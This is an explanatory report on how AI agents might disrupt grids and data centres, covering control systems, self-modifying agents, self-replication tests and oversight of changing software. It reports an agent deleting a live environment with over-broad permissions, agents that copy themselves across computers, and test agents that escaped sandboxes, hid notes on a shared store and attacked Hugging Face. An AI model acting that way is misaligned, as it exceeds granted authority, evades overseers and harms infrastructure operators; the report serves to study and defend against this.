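# Whether AI systems could disrupt power grids and data centres, and how AI software could be overseen

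## How grids and data centres are controlled, and the argument to be tested

A power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, substations and local lines that carries electricity from generators to homes and firms. A data centre is a building or campus full of servers, the computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The two depend on each other because data centres are among the largest single consumers of electricity, and grid companies run their networks with software. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds another connection. Developers train and run AI models in data centres, and some of those models now work as AI agents, which use tools, such as a command line or a control interface, to take a series of actions towards a goal.

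An AI agent that can operate a computer could in principle operate one that controls a power station or a cooling plant. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Grids and data centres differ from the internet because they contain heavy machinery, much of which reacts to physical measurements without needing a message from a control room.

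### Keeping supply and demand equal

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators must produce at each moment what users draw. North America has four large grids, called interconnections. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) compares each one to a single large machine because its generators rotate in step. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, is the non-profit body that writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, which includes the high-voltage network and large power stations but not local distribution lines. In the United States, these standards need approval from the federal energy regulator, FERC (FERC, *Reliability Explainer*).

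The speed of that machine is the frequency, normally 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). The machines speed up when generation exceeds demand and slow down when it falls short, and the frequency rises or falls with them. In steady conditions the frequency is the same across the whole interconnection, so this one number shows whether supply and demand match.

When a large generator suddenly disconnects, which NERC describes as a daily event, the remaining generators make up the lost power for the first seconds by giving up energy stored in their spinning mass. This slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency, which falls more slowly when more mass is spinning. Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, then respond to the lower frequency by admitting more steam, water or fuel. With a typical setting, a generator would go to full output if frequency fell by 5%, or 3 Hz,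 so a dip of 0.03 Hz raises its output by roughly 1% of its capacity. Motors also help, because they slow down and draw less power. These responses stop the fall without a central computer or a person, but they do not return frequency to 60 Hz.

That job belongs to the balancing authority, the organisation that matches generation to demand within one area of an interconnection. Over the next one to ten minutes its software, automatic generation control, raises or lowers the output of selected power stations. The software works from a quantity that engineers call area control error (ACE), in megawatts (MW):

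$$\mathrm{ACE} = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B\,(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, $B$ is the area's obligation to support frequency (a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz), and $I_{ME}$ corrects for known meter error. In NERC's worked example, an area with a $B$ of −50 has bought 300 MW and is taking in 310 MW, while frequency is 60.01 Hz. ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. Errors in the measurements carry through to ACE. If a faulty meter showed 290 MW coming in, ACE would be +15 MW, and the software would reduce generation in an area that was already generating too little.

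Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place, unlike frequency. Operators keep it within limits with equipment close to the problem. A short circuit on a line, which engineers call a fault, pulls voltage down sharply nearby and much less far away. *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, defines grid stability as the ability to keep both voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes, such as the loss of a large generator or a spike in demand.

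Protective relays are the grid's fastest defence. A relay measures conditions at one point, such as the current in a line, and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set limit. This happens within fractions of a second, according to *The Fantastic Machine*, an introduction to the grid by the software company Simple Thread. Some relays measure frequency instead and, if it falls too far, disconnect blocks of customers that planners have chosen in advance, so that the rest of the system can recover.

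A relay may stop the damage from a wrong command before an operator notices anything. But each line or generator that a relay disconnects shifts its load onto the remaining equipment. If that equipment overloads and disconnects in turn, the blackout spreads in what engineers call a cascade.

### Control rooms, SCADA and PLCs

Companies distinguish information technology (IT), which handles data for offices and customers, from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and run physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop as the basic unit of OT. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of a turbine bearing. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a signal to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The controller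 is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches or regulates a machine.

Grid equipment is spread over thousands of square miles, so utilities add another layer of control. Operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and command equipment at many sites. It collects readings from PLCs and similar field devices, displays them on control-room screens and sends commands back. According to NERC, most grid SCADA systems collect data from each device every two to six seconds. That is easily fast enough for balancing supply and demand but far too slow to catch a fault. Inside a power station, a separate control system runs the plant and exchanges data with SCADA.

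A command to open a distant breaker passes from an operator's screen to a control server, then over fibre, radio or a telephone line to a field device, and from there to the breaker. If the link fails, relays and other field devices can usually carry on with their local programs, but operators can no longer monitor the equipment. NIST describes a hypothetical cascading failure that begins without any false command. A communications failure prevents a transmission operator from monitoring the system, a large generating unit goes offline as a result, and the imbalance sets off the cascade.

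OT used to run on special hardware with no outside connection. Operators have since moved to standard computers, operating systems and network protocols, and added links to corporate networks and remote access for maintenance. NIST warns that this leaves OT much less isolated. The changes also make OT more like the systems that AI agents already operate. AI has played a modest part in grid control so far. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand, and operators preferred to have it only advise on critical decisions.

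### How a data centre gets its power, cooling and work

New data centres and other large sites now connect to the grid at 500 MW to 1.5 GW each. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers, describes the usual layout. A transformer lowers the incoming supply to roughly 11,000 to 15,000 volts for distribution around the building, and further transformers lower it to around 400 volts for the server racks. Between those transformers and the racks is normally an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that can take over from the grid supply without a gap.

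If grid voltage leaves the range that the computers tolerate, the UPS powers them, typically for one to two minutes at the largest sites and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial customers. If the grid has not recovered by then, back-up generators take over. Once started, they usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes, so the site cannot return to grid power immediately. Centres that train AI models often have no UPS for the computing equipment, because the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the work can resume.

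The design protects the computers, but grid operators want large consumers to stay connected through a brief disturbance, which is known as ride-through. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, notes recorded cases in which data centres instead disconnected from the grid in large numbers.

Servers turn their electricity into heat, and cooling can use as much as 30% to 40% of a site's electricity. Fans and pumps do most of the cooling, and a building automation system commonly controls them. That system is OT, even though the building houses IT. If the cooling fails and no spare unit takes over, the servers have to shut down.

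The computing work has its own control layer. Scheduling software, such as the widely used Slurm and Kubernetes, assigns jobs to machines and can start, pause or restart them. This changes how much electricity the building draws, even though the software operates no valves or breakers. The effect is clearest in AI training, where large groups of processors work in step and their consumption rises and falls together. If one machine fails, the whole job stops, and 30% to 50% of the active load can disappear almost at once. Meier and colleagues report that such stops and restarts can happen tens of times a day. They also describe a small pilot in which the software company Emerald AI, the chip maker Nvidia, an Arizona utility and a power research institute deliberately adjusted a cluster's demand by pausing jobs and changing the processors' speed. Someone who controls the scheduler can therefore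 change the site's electricity demand without entering the OT network.

### The argument in five premises

In the form in which newspapers carry it, the argument starts from self-improvement. Rafizadeh, in *AI*, a column for Arab News, imagines a system that builds a better version of itself, which then builds a better one again. Such a system might seek more computing power, interfere with digital infrastructure or resist attempts to shut it down. Rafizadeh calls these scenarios speculative. They also run together several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. Applied to a power grid or a data centre, the argument has five premises:

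1. An AI system changes itself in ways its overseers have not reviewed.
2. It reaches infrastructure controls.
3. It turns that access into physical effect.
4. The effect spreads beyond one site.
5. Nobody detects and stops it in time.

"Reaches" in premise 2 covers both access that a company grants on purpose and access that an agent gains by breaking in. The controls could be a SCADA server, a building automation system or, given the preceding paragraphs on demand, a job scheduler.

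An agent that gains access may still be unable to affect the equipment. It may be able to read an operator's screen but have no means of sending a command, and a relay or a local controller may limit what a command achieves. Premise 3 would require a route like those in NIST's list of possible OT incidents, which includes altering commands or alarm thresholds, giving operators false information that leads them to take the wrong action, and interfering with the systems that protect equipment. Premise 4 requires more than damage to one machine. An interconnection routinely absorbs the loss of a generator, so the disturbance has to exceed the reserves, hit several places at once or start a cascade.

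Premise 5 involves two separate tasks: noticing what the software is doing and halting it, and containing the electrical disturbance. Relays can contain the disturbance in a fraction of a second, even if nobody knows that an AI system caused it. A developer could detect a misbehaving agent within ten minutes, which is quick for a software investigation but much too late for a grid that became unstable in the first ten seconds. "In time" therefore has to mean soon enough for the particular physical process.

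Premise 1 gets most of the public attention, and the argument does not need it. Imagine that a utility lets an AI agent adjust the output of its power stations, and that the agent acts on a badly wrong forecast. The model is identical to the one the utility tested. Nothing has modified itself, and the harm is the same. CSIS raises a risk of this ordinary kind when it warns that faulty or poorly trained models could worsen reliability. The point also holds as a matter of probability. If $P_1$ to $P_5$ stand for the premises, with "it" in the last four meaning any AI system, changed or unchanged, then

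$$\Pr(P_1 \cap P_2 \cap P_3 \cap P_4 \cap P_5) \le \Pr(P_2 \cap P_3 \cap P_4 \cap P_5).$$

Someone who considers only systems that rewrite themselves will count some of the ways to a disruption and miss the rest.

Premise 1 can make the later premises more likely. Self-modification here means a change that an AI system makes to its own memory, tools, surrounding code or weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves), or to the training of its successor. Such a change might add a skill that the system lacked when its developers tested it, which bears on premises 2 and 3. It might also remove a safeguard. Many safeguards are in the scaffold, the ordinary software that gives a model instructions, memory and tools, and a line of code there may be all that makes an agent wait for human approval. The effect on premise 5 is perhaps the most general, because overseers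 approve a system based on tests of a particular version. After an unreviewed change, they may still be watching for the behaviour of the earlier version.

### Three causes of harm

The five premises don't explain why an AI system would do any of this, but there are three possibilities. In an accident, a system causes harm that nobody intended while staying within the authority its operators gave it, as the agent with the wrong forecast did. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal or a hostile government directs an agent against a utility. In the third case, the system pursues a goal outside its authority without anyone wanting it to. For instance, an agent instructed to finish a computing job might obtain a password that nobody gave it and change the cooling settings so that the job can continue.

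The Korea Times describes an agent as having gone "rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was asked to perform. This definition doesn't require consciousness or hostility, and the agent may only be trying to finish its job. If an operator lets an agent change cooling settings and it chooses a disastrous one, that is an accident, but if the operator had only let it read the settings, the same choice would exceed its authority. The distinction is harder to draw when instructions are vague. Criminal misuse and rogue action can also overlap, since an agent working for a criminal could exceed the criminal's instructions.

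These causes need different remedies. Better testing and hard limits on commands reduce accidents. To counter misuse, developers can refuse dangerous requests and utilities can guard their networks, but refusals do little if attackers run a model on their own machines. A system that exceeds its authority calls for tight permissions and for monitoring that does not rely on the system's own reports of its actions. Older security guidance covered the first two causes. The threat sources in NIST's summary include hostile governments, disgruntled employees, human error and natural disasters.

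The cause makes much less difference to the physical effects. A breaker opens the same way whether the command comes from a careless agent, a criminal's agent or a human intruder without AI, and the grid's response depends on which equipment disconnects and when. Attacks by people and ordinary equipment failures are therefore evidence about premises 3 and 4, even when no AI system was involved.

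## What it means for an AI system to modify itself

The first premise, that an AI system changes itself in ways its overseers have not reviewed, covers very different kinds of change. Suppose a utility uses an AI agent to forecast the next day's electricity demand. The agent might save a note that its forecasts for one town run too low, and read that note before every later forecast. It might write a program for collecting weather data and use it from then on. With the right access, it might retrain its weights on last year's errors. The company that developed the model might use it to write code for the next model. The agent might also copy itself to a second computer.

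| What changes | Who normally approves it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or instructions | Often nobody, once the operator has switched the feature on | The saved text, sometimes without its earlier versions |
| Scaffold and tools | The engineer responsible for the code, or an automatic test | A history of the code, if the agent works where one exists |
| Weights | The developer that runs the training | Training logs and a new file of numbers |
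| The successor model | The developer's researchers and managers | Code history, experiment logs and tests of the new model |
| The number of copies | The owner of the receiving computer, or nobody if the agent broke in | Files and network traffic on both computers |

Memory gets the least review, although a saved instruction can change an agent's behaviour as much as new code can. A person can read a saved instruction, but a change to the weights is much harder to inspect because it alters billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

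A model's weights normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. A customer's agent that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, sends its requests to the developer's computers and has no access to the weights. Systems can train themselves under a developer's control. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2017 in which programs reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves, but people wrote that training procedure and decided when to run it. For their own self-improving agent, Zhang and colleagues left retraining to future work because it takes so much computing, and let the agent rewrite its scaffold instead.

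### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Gödel machine is an idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. It is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, a command line and a file editor. It then repeats five steps:

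1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and a large number of offspring lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
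5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in published software. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of them, compared with 20.0% for the original. Many of the improvements were mundane, such as displaying part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and using another model to pick the best one. Two of the changes leading to the best agent lowered the score, which is why the archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its successors. Its gains tapered off quickly, so the agents' improvements to themselves seem to have made them better at improving further.

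Scores like these tend to overstate the system's ability, because a search that keeps whatever does best on a small test partly selects for luck on that test. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the 50 tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on the full set, the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%.

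Newer systems score higher. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by the performance of their descendants instead of their own. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a score of 56.7% for it on 60 SWE-bench tasks. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent draws on comparisons across many tasks and family lines before it changes its code, instead of reacting to one recent failure. With a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% through changes to the scaffold alone. The systems used different models and tasks, so their scores don't give a fair ranking. But the Mendel result compares one model with itself, and the model solved most of the tasks it had first failed once it had better software around it.

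Approval in these experiments was largely automatic. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code and could trace each agent's ancestry through the archive, but the system kept or discarded agents based on a test. They ran everything under time limits in a sandbox, which isolates software from the rest of the computer, and found no harmful behaviour. They warn that a change made only to raise a coding score could introduce a security flaw that the tests don't measure.

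Some designs have stricter checks. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 has a separate verification step after each change. That agent went from 17% to 53% on a different sample of SWE-bench tasks. Another system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for the agent to tailor its changes to the test.

Other designs leave less room for checks. Zhang and colleagues kept the selection procedure and the archive out of the agents' reach. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a 2026 system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task, so there is no natural pause for review. General-purpose models now do something similar without a special design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber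 range* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that agents in a cyber test "built or repaired their own tools".

### Copies on other computers

When an AI system copies itself, it modifies itself only in a loose sense, since a perfect copy behaves just like the original. Copying matters for oversight because switching off the original leaves the copy running.

In 2026, Palisade Research, a security research group, tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and leave a working copy of a model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 succeeded in 0% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. The best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download,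 also reached 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and some are based on only 36 attempts.

The 81% figure also needs qualifying because the Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, an open-weight model. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. One Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first computer to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one complete chain per thousand attempts, although an agent that can retry isn't limited to one attempt at each computer. Another Qwen model did complete a chain of three.

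The conditions favoured the agents, which were instructed to replicate and given a named target. Each target had a single weakness that was fairly easy to exploit, with no further layers of defence. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the researchers expect hardened defences to stop most attempts immediately, and a rogue agent would also have to find vulnerable computers with powerful enough processors. There is less evidence on whether models would copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves under operational pressure, when they had access to software that manages a group of servers.

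Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed their rules on autonomous replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved the ability to a research category, so a model no longer has to wait for safeguards just because it can replicate.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

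A model that helps to develop the next one changes the product line without changing itself, and a utility that buys the new version gets software that the earlier model helped to develop. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models in their own AI research before releasing them to the public. A model that no outsider has examined can therefore influence its successor.

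According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

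In that exercise, people set the goal and the measure of success. Claude is worse at choosing a direction. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive path, and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

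Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which an AI system "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. In October Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

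People still approve much of this work, but software does more and more of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is added. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Human review has become a bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as a decision or an approval. This suggests that people still control many of the steps, but it also gives the company a reason to let agents proceed without asking.

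All this AI-led work has so far produced a much smaller change in how fast models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Argentine newspaper Diario Popular reports in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* that METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Most of that use involved AI assisting people.

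METR has doubts about its own estimate. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

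Some Anthropic employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold in informal polls. That is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If half the work goes twelve times faster ($p = 0.5$, $s = 12$), $S$ is about 1.8. Even if that half took no time, $S$ would only be 2. For much greater acceleration, AI would have to take over more of the remaining work, such as choosing problems and judging results. Researchers disagree about how likely that is. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further.

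### An agent reviewed in March and changed by June

Suppose the utility reviews and approves its forecasting agent in March. By June the agent has rewritten most of its tools. It still has the same weights, supplier and name on the utility's list of approved software, but it is not obvious whether it is still the system the utility reviewed.

For some purposes it clearly is. The utility is as responsible for the agent in June as it was in March, even if the agent has rewritten itself since. But a review also produces findings about what a system can and will do, and those can go out of date without any change to the weights. When Zhang and colleagues tested a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of the tasks in their original scaffold and 59.5% in the best of the rewritten ones. A reviewer who had tested only the first combination would have underestimated the second by a factor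 of about three. Their whole search took about two weeks, so several such searches could be run between March and June.

Software changes constantly, so the utility would never finish reviewing if every change cancelled the whole review. Some findings can survive a change, because different findings depend on different parts of the system. The amount of rewritten code is therefore a poor guide to how much of the review still holds. Suppose the reviewers found in March that the agent's account had no permission to send commands to power stations. If the utility enforces that on a separate server, new tools don't affect it. If the reviewers found that the forecasts were accurate to within 3%, they need to measure again, because the new tools may have changed the forecasts. If they found that the agent always waited for a person's approval, they need to check that the rule is still there, since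 it may have been a single line in the scaffold.

In March, the utility could also have reviewed the process by which the agent changes, checking where new tools may run, which tests they must pass and which files the agent cannot edit. Some rules for software that changes after approval take this approach. The June agent would then count as reviewed, as long as it had stayed within those limits. Zhang and colleagues' experiment used a similar approach, running agents that kept changing in a fixed sandbox with fixed tests. The approach is weaker for a system like Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. If the agent can edit the limits, a review of the process can go out of date as easily as a review of the agent.

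So the utility's test results apply to the June agent only in the respects that the rewriting could not affect, because in every other respect the utility tested a different piece of software.

### What self-modification adds to the risk for infrastructure

Self-modification can make an agent more capable, but the evidence for this comes mainly from programming, where an agent can try many versions and get a clear score for each. An agent without a good simulator would have to practise on a working grid, where it could not try 80 ways of operating a substation and keep the best, because the first serious mistake would probably alert the operators.

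Self-modification can also make an agent harder to remove. A saved note or an altered tool survives a restart, so an operator who wants to return to an earlier version has to restore the old files as well. Copies make removal harder still because, as Air and colleagues point out, every copy must be disabled. A PLC could not hold a copy of a large model. Even the smaller Qwen models in their tests ran on the kind of processor found in data centres, so a copy is much more likely to be in a data centre than in a substation.

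But rewriting its own code does not give an agent a missing password or a connection to a network it cannot reach. If a utility's SCADA server accepts commands only from two workstations in the control room, an agent elsewhere cannot control it, however good its tools are, unless it first steals a password, exploits a weakness or gets someone to grant it access. Greater skill makes the first two more likely to succeed. In Palisade's tests, the agents obtained passwords through weaknesses that the researchers had left in the targets. A copy gains whatever connections its new computer has, but the agent must first get into that computer to put the copy there.

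## How AI systems get access to infrastructure, with and without permission

An AI system connected to a generator may have a lot of control over it or almost none. With the least access, the system only reads temperature and vibration data and reports anything unusual. With a little more, it advises the operator, for instance to reduce output before a bearing overheats. It could also prepare the command and send it once the operator agrees. With the most access, it sends commands without asking anyone.

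| Degree of access | What the AI system can do | What can stop a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Analyse measurements | The system has no way to send a command |
| Advising | Recommend an action | The operator's judgement |
| Acting after approval | Send a command once a person agrees | The person's approval, then limits in the control system |
| Acting alone | Send commands without asking | Limits in the control system, and protective relays |

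The permissions on the system's account determine which row applies, whatever the utility calls the arrangement. If a utility wants an agent only to read data but gives it an account that can also change settings, the agent can act alone. Human approval adds little protection if an operator approves two hundred commands a day without reading them. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a safety problem that the AI has missed.

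### What operators use AI for

CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure from cyberattack, published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. The agencies sort uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. On single machines, some PLCs run small pre-trained models that spot abnormal readings, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. In the control room, models search SCADA data for early signs of a fault and alert the operators. Other models use data from a whole site to predict when equipment will need maintenance or to recommend actions to staff. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, typically work on the business network, sometimes with data exported from OT.

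The AI that acts alone in operational technology is usually small and narrow. A model that classifies sensor readings in a programmable logic controller can't write a program or search for a password. General-purpose agents can do both, but operators mostly keep them further from the machinery.

Recent work on the grid fits this pattern. In November 2026 Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory described an AI model that analyses the many possible states of a power grid. In demonstration projects, the model did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*. Faster calculations may change what an operator decides, but the operator still sends the command, as grid operators told the International Energy Agency they preferred.

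A utility can also acquire AI unintentionally. CISA notes that equipment makers are building AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency, and that some of these devices need an internet connection. It advises utilities to have suppliers list every AI feature in the contract and let the utility switch those features off.

Data-centre operators have given AI systems more direct control than grid operators have. Google said in 2018 that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations to staff. A local control system checked each command against safety limits, and staff could take back control at any time. Cooling is easier to hand over to an AI system than a grid is, because temperatures usually change over minutes and one company owns all the equipment and bears the losses from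 a mistake.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI control of operational technology (OT) without human involvement. They consider large language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions, because the models can produce plausible but false information. They also recommend keeping ordinary automation or manual control as a fallback, and sending data from the OT network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. This last measure most directly affects whether an agent can reach the controls. All of these measures are voluntary, and every connection a utility adds for convenience weakens the protection they provide.

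### How well agents handle grid planning

Utilities have less reason to give agents more access if the agents can't do the work. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, tested this in a study led from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They found five published agents designed for power grids, built a typical one from the features these had in common, and set it six planning tasks. Each task had a difficulty level based on the number of separate operations it required:

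- **Level 1:** find every point on the grid that could take a new 100 MW load without breaching voltage or line limits.
- **Level 2:** check whether a 100 MW generator at each point could supply enough reactive power, which supports voltage, while running at full output.
- **Level 3:** connect a 50 MW load, then test what happens if any one nearby line, generator or load fails.
- **Level 4:** find the smallest reserve of generation with which the grid survives any single failure.
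- **Level 5:** repeat the Level 3 test for pairs of failures.
- **Level 6:** do the same and propose remedies.

The agent solved only Levels 1 and 2, and only on grids with 100 or 1,000 connection points. With an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, it succeeded in all ten attempts at each level. With a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it solved Level 2 every time but Level 1 only five times out of ten. It solved no level on grids with 10,000 or 100,000 points, the larger of which was meant to represent a transmission network together with its local lines. At Level 3, the GPT-5.4 version never ran a failure through the power-flow software because it focused on working out what counted as a failure.

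Ordinary software caused much of the trouble. In the five failed attempts at Level 1, the agent detected that it had left out part of the load and tried again, but a fault in the program's stored results returned the old answer. Attempts on the larger grids failed because the code was slow and passed the model more data than it could take in. Tsybina and colleagues report that a newer version already responds to the two easiest tasks on the 10,000-point grid. The harder tasks failed partly because nobody had yet written the tools for them. Changes to the scaffold, the software around the model, have produced large gains on programming tasks and could do the same here.

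The study is better evidence about how agents can help a utility than about the harm they could cause, because it tested them on planning tasks that allowed time to check the answer and involved no live equipment. An agent that can't work out how to relieve an overloaded line may still be able to open a breaker if it has an account that permits it.

### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that service was interrupted for 13 hours.

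Amazon blames user error for what it describes as a brief interruption. It says a role, meaning a set of permissions, was misconfigured and allowed more than it should have. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption.

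These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro made the change, and overly broad permissions cause damage only when someone or something uses them. According to Gizmodo, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions, which let it act without approval. Amazon has since required a second person's review for access to live systems.

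It is harder to tell whether this was an isolated case. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". It cites CNBC as reporting that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting for which Amazon prepared the document. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI. It also says the Financial Times' report of a second outage at its cloud business is entirely false, though several employees had described one to the newspaper.

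Deleting and rebuilding a faulty environment is a reasonable way to repair many kinds of software. Doing this to a spending tool interrupted service for some hours. An agent that took the same approach with operational technology (OT) could do more lasting damage, because a utility can't restore a burnt-out transformer from a backup.

### The Hugging Face incident

Kiro had permission to change the system it changed. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into systems they had no permission to enter, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

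OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, to decide which safeguards they needed before release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a specific weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran in sandboxes without internet access and with reduced safeguards. OpenAI also meant them to work separately. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

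The problem began two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. By the end of the month, an agent had reached the internet through the same store. An internal team saw signs of both, but the people who dealt with the next problem did not learn how significant those signs were. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went out of service. The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, incidentally erasing the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July.

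OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

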